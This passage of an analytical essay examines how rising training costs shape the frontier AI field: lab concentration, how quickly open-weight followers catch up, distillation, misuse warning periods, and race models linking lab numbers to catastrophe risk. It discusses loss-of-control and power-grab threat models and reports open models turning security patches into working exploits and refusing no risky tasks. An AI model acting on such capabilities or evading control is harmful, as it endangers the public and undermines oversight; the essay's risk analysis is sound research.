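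Two companies receive most of the money, which is a problem for other labs. Korinek and Vipra warned that the market might "tip", as the markets for search engines and social networks did, leaving one or a few dominant firms after a period of fierce competition and heavy losses. Users' reluctance to switch could contribute to this, as could the data that a popular product collects, which can help improve the next one. But network effects, which make a social network more useful as more people join, are much weaker for AI models.

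They also describe a cause that search engines never had, which is that a lab with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster, so its lead can grow with each round. Labs have started to use their own systems this way. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. But a lead grows like this only if rivals lack similar tools, and rivals currently have them.

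Events since 2024 give the tipping theory mixed support. Most of the revenue goes to two firms, but the early leader did not keep its lead. At the end of 2023, products built on OpenAI's models had 69 per cent of the market for generative AI. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, growing from $1 billion in annualized revenue to $65 billion in about 19 months. Part of the difference between the two is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share.

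Korinek and Vipra also worried that a large technology company would control a lab by supplying its chips. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models. OpenAI has since signed deals with Google and Amazon, which makes it less dependent on any one provider. But the labs are still less independent of one another than an effective number of 4.5 suggests. Google invests in Anthropic, rents it chips and competes with it, and SpaceX now competes with Anthropic while renting it computing capacity.

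Meta's experience suggests that money and chips are not enough to reach the frontier. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, though it used many of them for advertising and its social networks. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited top researchers with offers of enormous pay. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to try to catch up.

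Talent could explain part of this. It takes years to train people who can build frontier models, and Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Researchers also prefer to work where they have the most compute, so a lab that falls behind in chips may lose them. However, Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* shows that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

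Weak demand explains xAI's retreat better than a shortage of chips does. xAI owns the world's largest data centre and had already trained the largest documented model, so it evidently has chips. It had too few customers to make more from using all those chips itself than from renting to Anthropic. In China the shortage of chips seems to matter more, although finance is also a constraint. Rhodium found that Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because the company had difficulty obtaining AI chips.

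Rising training costs are only one reason the field is small, and perhaps not the main one at the very top. They have shut out universities and most start-ups. Once a company can raise tens of billions of dollars, its success depends more on finding customers if it is American, or on getting chips if it is Chinese. Cheaper training wouldn't necessarily bring more American labs to the frontier, and looser export controls might add Chinese ones even if costs kept rising.

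### Labs and states

All five labs in the table belong to American companies, and their closest followers are Chinese. The American and Chinese governments therefore have authority over nearly every developer near the frontier. The effective number of states is 1.3 if one counts only these two countries and weights each by its share of their combined AI investment, using Rhodium's figures.

For loss of control and misuse, the number of governments with authority over the labs (two) may matter more than the number of labs (five or ten), because a government can impose safety rules on every lab in its territory. The US government has much less power over Chinese labs. It can make chips harder for them to get, but it can't order them to test a model or keep its weights private.

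Rival labs could help a government resist a power grab by the head of one lab. But if the government itself attempted one, it might be able to compel all five labs, and having several in the same country would then offer much less protection.

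## How fast capabilities spread to those who spend less

Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, but more can pay to train one as good as the frontier was a year or two earlier. The cost of reaching a given capability falls as chips improve and as better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Followers can also copy the leaders. The faster this happens, the less time high costs limit a dangerous capability to a few organisations. This matters most for the risk of misuse.

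### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions, from money into compute and from compute into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns money into compute, f_a turns compute into performance, and p is the performance that results. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. If p stays the same, the money needed to reach it falls, which is the access effect. If i stays the same, performance rises, which is the performance effect.

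Falling training costs can quickly bring a capability within reach of those who spend less. Training a program to label photographs from a standard collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the cost.

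Pilz and colleagues imagine a dangerous capability that appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. The organisations that spend most on compute cross the threshold first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by academics and individuals. By then the biggest spenders have more capable models and may have found another dangerous capability.

The simple version of the model makes three false assumptions: that budgets stay constant, that everybody benefits equally from new methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. On the other hand, anyone can use an open-weight model without paying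 to train it.

Followers also benefit when there is a limit to how much performance is useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value. Some kinds of misuse may have a similar limit. Once a model can do everything an attacker needs, a more capable model doesn't increase the danger from that kind of misuse, and followers' models will become as dangerous as the leader's in that respect.

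Some dangerous models might never be expensive to train, so the high price of frontier training would offer no protection against them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what was used for GPT-3, a model from the same period. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools that need little training compute could help someone develop a weapon.

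### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The time a follower needs to match a leader's model is

t = ln R ÷ ln(a × h)

where R is the leader's spending on the model divided by the follower's budget, a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, h is the yearly growth in price-performance and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that efficiency triples each year while price-performance grows 1.49-fold, as it has recently. The cost of a fixed capability then falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 18 months.

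The threefold rate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of running models on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. For frontier models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The gain was about 3-fold a year after limiting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This rate is for running models, and training efficiency may not improve at the same rate. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a similar rate for training, about 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, found somewhat higher rates, broadly consistent with earlier work.

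Other estimates are much further apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A survey of the evidence by Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, ends with a best guess of 6.3-fold. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds 1.6-fold. At the high end is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The choice makes a large difference to the wait:

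| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the rate | Wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 32 months |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 18 months |
| 6.3-fold | Eli | 12 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, towards the high end | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 6 months |

The lowest and highest rates measure different things. Gundlach holds the training data and model size fixed, but Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. Followers can use better data, so the 1.6-fold rate probably understates how quickly they catch up. MIRI's estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Some of those models probably learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so the estimate may count copying as efficiency. That makes it a poor measure of scientific progress but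 perhaps a reasonable guide to how quickly followers catch up.

An average rate also does not show who benefits. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two, and those innovations together saved less than a factor of ten. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

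Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching to an early form of transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and all the innovations they examined would together cut it by a factor of 3,360. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have cut it by a factor of just 20 over a decade in which chips improved about 32-fold. The researchers conclude that new algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones.

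The smaller a follower's budget, the more this hurts it. On these figures, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute gets about half the leader's advantage. A university or criminal group with a millionth of the leader's compute gets very little, and would find it much harder to train a dangerous model from scratch than the average rates suggest.

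The finding could also mean that past progress exaggerates what followers can save today. A follower that copies one transformer with another saves nothing by using a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve in efficiency by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version:

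C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. A follower in that position would have to wait for chips alone to close a tenfold gap, which would take nearly six years.

The evidence for gains that depend on scale is suggestive but limited. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 require extrapolating a long way, and none of the innovations studied is more recent than that year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for a similar effect in published results and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because labs kept adding compute. If so, slower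 compute growth could lead them to look for methods that work on smaller budgets, which would strengthen the access effect.

### How far behind the followers are

Followers have been catching up in months, much sooner than the extreme version implies and usually sooner than the 18 months in the example. Most measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models using its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3). For a while there was no lag, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored level with the best closed model. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

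Both averages are short partly because Epoch AI uses a lenient test of whether a follower has caught up. It counts an open-weight model as level if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's, which is easier to achieve when scores are noisy. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would raise the 2026 lag from four months to six. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which suggests a lag of about seven months, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared.

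The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on which tests are used. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and makers of open-weight models seem to do so more. The lag is roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, compared with four to six on public ones. Some of that difference may come from faulty hosting, since testers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside companies, which may not set them up correctly. But tuning probably explains more of the difference. If so, the longer lag better reflects how the models handle unfamiliar work.

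For misuse, a test of the dangerous skill itself is more informative than a general score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber skills by six to seven months as of October 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because it has few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker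 would face.

A developer's own results can make the lag look much shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known security flaws. Epoch AI places the same model six to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

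Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. This shows how quickly a lead can shrink, though high scores on general benchmarks don't disprove Amodei's estimate about cyber capabilities.

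Together, these results support a lag of four to ten months, closer to four for specific skills on familiar tests and closer to ten for long or unfamiliar tasks.

An average lag can also be a poor guide to when followers will match today's frontier. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles. A frontier lab jumps ahead by finding something new, then other labs work out what it did and close in. The lag looks short at the end of a cycle, but it is little help in predicting the next jump. According to AISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026 that it had ever seen, and its measured lag does not predict when open-weight models will repeat them. If the lag Epoch AI reported in October is counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, that model matches closed models from early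 2026, before the April jumps.

A more serious flaw in the data is that all these measurements start when the leading lab releases a model, though the lab may already have been using it for some time. If a lab keeps a model to itself for four months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months but the real lag is eight. Models that are never released do not appear in the data at all.

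All the months when a lab keeps a new model hidden add to the risk of a power grab, because the lab's leaders have the capability the whole time. Those months help defenders prepare for misuse only if the lab tells them what the model can do or lets them use it.

### Why followers arrive so soon

Part of the explanation is that the follower's budget was fixed in the 18-month example, but in practice followers also spend more each year. If the follower's budget starts at a tenth of the leader's and also grows 3.5-fold a year, the wait falls from 18 months to 10. With a starting budget of a third of the leader's and the same growth rate, the wait is less than 5 months.

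Budgets can't fully explain how quickly other developers catch up, though. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within one point of Grok 4 in under five months, using less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's estimated compute. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so the second comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. Even so, the reductions in compute seem too large to have come from half a year of ordinary algorithmic progress.

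Followers can spend less on research by learning from earlier work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. Several labs also built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Seeing that an approach works may be enough to persuade rivals to pursue it.

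Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders also copy good ideas from followers, especially when the followers publish them. A lab that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. Z.ai and MiniMax also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy finished methods.

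Distillation favours followers more strongly. A follower sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower's model learns from worked solutions made possible by the leader's spending, instead of finding its own by trial and error. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion fragments of text are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from exchanges with Anthropic's Claude.

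Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A student model can't be made much smaller without losing ability. R1 solved 80 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, a student with 32 billion weights solved 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs to practise solving problems itself as well as train on another model's answers.

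The US government regards distillation as a major threat to the American lead. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In November, an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the lead is narrowing. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credits the model to good work on data, algorithms and training tasks.

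Measured lags cannot settle this dispute. If distillation cuts a follower's costs by a factor of four, a tenth of the leader's budget buys as much as 40 per cent would without distillation, and the wait in the example drops from 18 months to about 7. That shorter wait fits the data well, but a follower could also achieve it without distilling if it spent more than a tenth.

If distillation is the main reason Chinese labs lag by so little, American labs could lengthen the lag by detecting suspicious customers or by keeping their best models to themselves. If Chinese labs are mostly applying known methods well, those measures would achieve little, and access to chips would matter more.

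### What the delay is worth against misuse

Once any developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model, anyone who can rent a few chips can run it, so people who want to misuse AI don't need to train it themselves. Whether they can get such a model therefore depends on the budget of the richest follower willing to publish weights, and hardly at all on their own budget.

Running a model is cheap compared with training one. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. An attacker with such a card doesn't need to rent hardware from a company that might notice the attack.

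Rising frontier costs should give the world more warning if followers cannot keep up. If frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.5-fold, a follower whose budget never grew would fall about ten months further behind each year. The leading open-weight models have not fallen behind at anything like that rate. Their average lag on Epoch AI's general index rose by about a month between the two measurements, which used slightly different methods, and AISI found that their lag in cyber skills shrank. High costs may be why these models lag by several months at all, but the continuing rise in costs has not made the lag noticeably longer.

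Rising training costs could still delay the spread of capabilities by making developers less willing to give their models away. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to charge for it, and most of what customers spend on DeepSeek's open-weight models already goes to other firms. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Epoch AI sees signs of a similar change at Alibaba. However, Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success, and one well-funded developer that keeps releasing its models openly is enough to end the delay for everybody.

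Closed models can also be misused. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed models to plan attacks. A lab that discovers such customers can block them and improve its safeguards, but it can do neither once it has published the model's weights. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

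Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users a "critical period". They want large developers to test for such capabilities and share the results with governments. Developers could also give trusted defenders early access to their best models, so they can find weaknesses before attackers do. Governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which would help even if the relevant knowledge became widely available.

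Several months' warning could be enough to secure some software, because developers can repair a flaw quickly once they know about it, and an advanced model can help them find it. But a repair protects only the people who have installed it, and attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't easily update, so a warning of four to ten months is probably too short for many of them.

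The cyber warning period may already be over for some capabilities. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, and interprets a call to action from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission of this. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The remaining lag still has some value because the most capable closed models can do things that freely available ones can't.

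The delay helps defenders less in biology, because new laws on DNA orders, stocks of protective equipment and new vaccines usually take longer than the measured lags. Governments would have to start before anyone demonstrates the danger. Pilz and colleagues also point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. If attackers have that kind of advantage, a few months' warning is best used to prevent publication of the weights, which requires the agreement of every developer able to produce them.

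Where defence is possible, the performance effect gives defenders an advantage that outlasts the initial delay. By the time a capability reaches the public, frontier labs have better models and far more compute to run them on, so they could search for flaws on a scale few attackers could match. This benefit of a costly frontier depends on the labs making their best systems available for defence. Some defensive uses would also require access to sensitive networks or private messages, which carries its own dangers.

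Loss of control is different because a defender can't necessarily use the stronger model safely. If systems above a certain level of capability are uncontrollable, a careful lab may recognise the danger and decide not to deploy one. Other developers will still reach that level later through the access effect, and one of them may be less careful. The careful lab's restraint leaves time for research into control, but that research helps only if the later developers learn of it and use it.

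## Whether fewer, richer labs take fewer risks

The argument that rising cost lowers risk depends on a few labs hurrying less than many would. Nobody can test this by experiment, so researchers have built formal models in which labs choose between speed and safety. In nearly all of these models, the catastrophe is an accident that ruins every lab, including the one that caused it. The results therefore apply to loss of control, but only weakly to misuse or a power grab.

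### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

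A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Once no team can do better by changing its own level of safety, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

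or zero if μ is at least as large as e × n. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

In the same example, the risk rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five if each team knows its own capability or every team's. Teams that know they are weak take more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

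When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends only on enmity and on its lead over the second team. If that lead is Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ ÷ e

up to complete safety. At full enmity a lead of 0.2 produces an 80 per cent chance of disaster, whether the leader has one rival or nine. Extra teams add risk only because they make it more likely that somebody is close behind.

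This weakens the argument that rising costs will curb racing between labs. The labs that survive high costs are those that can raise similar sums, and today's leaders are nearly level. Going from five labs to two would greatly reduce the pressure on the leader if the second were far behind, but the pressure may hardly change if the two are evenly matched.

Rising costs could also reduce risk by raising μ. A high μ means that talent, chips and money decide the race and that skipping precautions helps a team little. Training that requires enormous amounts of compute might raise μ, since a team can't make up for a missing data centre by skipping tests. In all of Armstrong and colleagues' cases, a higher μ means less risk.

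When μ is high, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ at 5, e at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take chances here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But if capabilities are public, the same μ and e give a risk of 9.7 per cent with two teams and 21.9 per cent with five. The second case describes AI today better because benchmarks are public, although labs keep some models hidden.

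### How long a lab is willing to wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs choose to develop AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research, with safety's share fixed at 5 per cent.

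In this model, having a powerful AI system in use adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. Going slowly lets labs reach each level of capability knowing more, but it also leaves them exposed for longer at each level. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts all later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, so waiting usually reduces the overall risk. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only add risk.

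Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every lab took a month longer. One lab that waits alone removes only its own part of that, V ÷ N, where N is the number of labs. It accepts the delay if this outweighs what it gives up:

V ÷ N > r + κ(N − 1)π ÷ N

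Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The monthly discount rate r measures how much less a profit is worth if it arrives a month later. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much being ahead helps, with each month of lead multiplying a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. The prize share π is the fraction of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. If the prize is worth Π and each of the N labs keeps a business worth B whoever wins, then π = Π ÷ (Π + NB).

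The two terms describe two reasons to hurry. A lab ignores most of the danger that its speed creates, because most of the loss would fall on others, and it can take the prize from its rivals by arriving sooner. For three labs Gan uses r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 (or 7.5 per cent) and π = 0.5:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

If a month's delay by every lab would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 74 per cent, none of the three would choose to wait. The chance would have to fall to about 73 per cent for them to do so. Under a common rule that slows all labs equally, no lab falls behind and the labs take all of the danger into account, so the threshold is only r.

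| Labs | Hurdle (per month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Four and five labs share the same risk because they have already moved all the compute they can into research.

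These percentages follow from illustrative assumptions and don't estimate the real danger. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers them "for the sake of example". Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The row for three labs is an input, and the model produces only the differences between that row and the others. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the gap between racing and restraint shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

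The formula suggests that risk falls most when two labs become one. Going from three labs to two lowers the scenario's risk by 22 percentage points. With a single lab, the second term disappears and the first shrinks to r, so the lab would act as if under a common rule and run a 6 per cent risk, 47 points less than with two labs. Shrinking the field from five labs to two would therefore bring only part of the safety benefit. The rest would require a monopoly, which is also the case that raises the strongest fear of a power grab. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, and a sole American lab with a Chinese competitor would still be racing.

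### Fewer sources of danger

In the table, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect on behaviour. But it means that when one lab leaves, the others' systems become more dangerous, which is an odd assumption about real labs.

Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle becomes 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Losing a competitor now makes the remaining labs only slightly more patient, and adding one to a field of three also makes each lab slightly more patient. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, because each could cause a disaster. When three labs become two, the risk falls from 75 per cent to 60 or less, and most of that fall would happen even if the remaining two didn't slow down.

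The second version seems closer to the truth, at least for labs that don't share weaknesses. Fewer labs means less risk of losing control in both versions, but in the second the benefit has little to do with racing.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that the race could end without a rule or a merger if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also speed up every other lab, so each would have to count the full danger it was adding. In the model, this removes both reasons to hurry, and labs slow down to the same pace as under a common rule.

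In practice, labs fall far short of sharing all their findings with every other lab at once. A lab that delays publication keeps its lead in the meantime, and a lab that withholds its best ideas still has a reason to race. Open-weight releases by trailing labs don't end the race between the leaders either. Rising costs probably make labs less willing to give away what they find. Sharing findings with every lab would also give them to developers with weaker safeguards, so it could make misuse easier even as it reduced racing.

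### When two labs race as hard as three

Suppose that rising costs drive one of Gan's three labs out of the race. With two labs left, π rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because there are fewer other businesses for the prize to be compared with. In the baseline version the hurdle is

2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0%

Now suppose that the same rise in cost makes it more important to arrive first. The hurdle returns to its old level of about 8.3 per cent if

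κ = (8.3% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 12.9%

which is about 1.7 times the original 7.5 per cent. A one-year lead would then multiply a lab's odds against its rival by 4.7 instead of 2.5. The two labs would spend half their compute on research, just as the three did, and the scenario's risk would be back at 75 per cent. In the version with fixed danger per lab, an increase of only about 11 per cent in κ would restore the old speed, though the risk would stay near 60 per cent because there is one lab fewer.

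A lab that owes rent on its chips however it uses them might well feel that it has to beat its rivals. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, citing the company's stock-market filing, that if Anthropic missed certain obligations, it could default on others and lose its access to computing.

In Gan's terms, debts like these mainly reduce B, the value a lab keeps if it loses the race. As B falls, the prize becomes a larger share of what is at stake. If a losing lab kept nothing, π would be 1 and the hurdle for two labs would be 8.0 per cent. Debt could therefore cancel nearly all the benefit of having one fewer competitor, even if a head start mattered no more than before.

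Impatient investors would raise r as well. Gan uses a rate equivalent to 3 per cent a year. Investors wanted 8.5 per cent interest on the riskiest part of the debt behind Anthropic's data centres, and at that rate the hurdle for two labs would be 5.9 per cent. The hurdle would return to 8.3 per cent if investors required about 25 per cent a year, which is high for an established company but not for a risky young one.

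Wealth has the opposite effect if a lab keeps it after coming second. If each of the two labs has a business worth as much as the prize, π is one third and the hurdle falls to 3.0 per cent. A rich lab with little debt has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to fear from coming second, so two labs with the same computing budget could behave differently depending on how they paid for it.

Anthropic looks more like a rich lab than a desperate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, which limits what outside investors can demand. But Mills stresses that investors in a listed company will want it to have better models than its competitors. Anthropic also warns in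 the filing that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

A lab that has promised to pay for chips can also earn money by using them to serve customers. Gan leaves this revenue out of the labs' calculations, but it gives an indebted lab an alternative to racing. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would require frontier companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers, which would let them keep earning while their research slowed down.

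This alternative works only if customers stay with a lab whose models have fallen behind. There is a little evidence that they do, at least for a while. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in the third quarter of 2026 than they had before. Its revenue still grew 45 per cent that quarter, to $16.8 billion. This is only one quarter in a booming market, but it doesn't suggest that the lab that gets ahead first wins all the customers.

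That could change if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Mowshowitz describes such self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. A lead that grows by itself would raise κ regardless of what the labs owed.

On this evidence, investor pressure could cancel the reduction in risk-taking that comes from having fewer labs, but nothing shows that it has. Pressure from rivals is much easier to document. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same month, so fundraising may also have influenced the decision.

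### One lab slows down

Gan's model gives Kaplan some support. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three made the same cut. Milder restraint by one lab does no better in proportion. If one lab cuts its research to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three did so.

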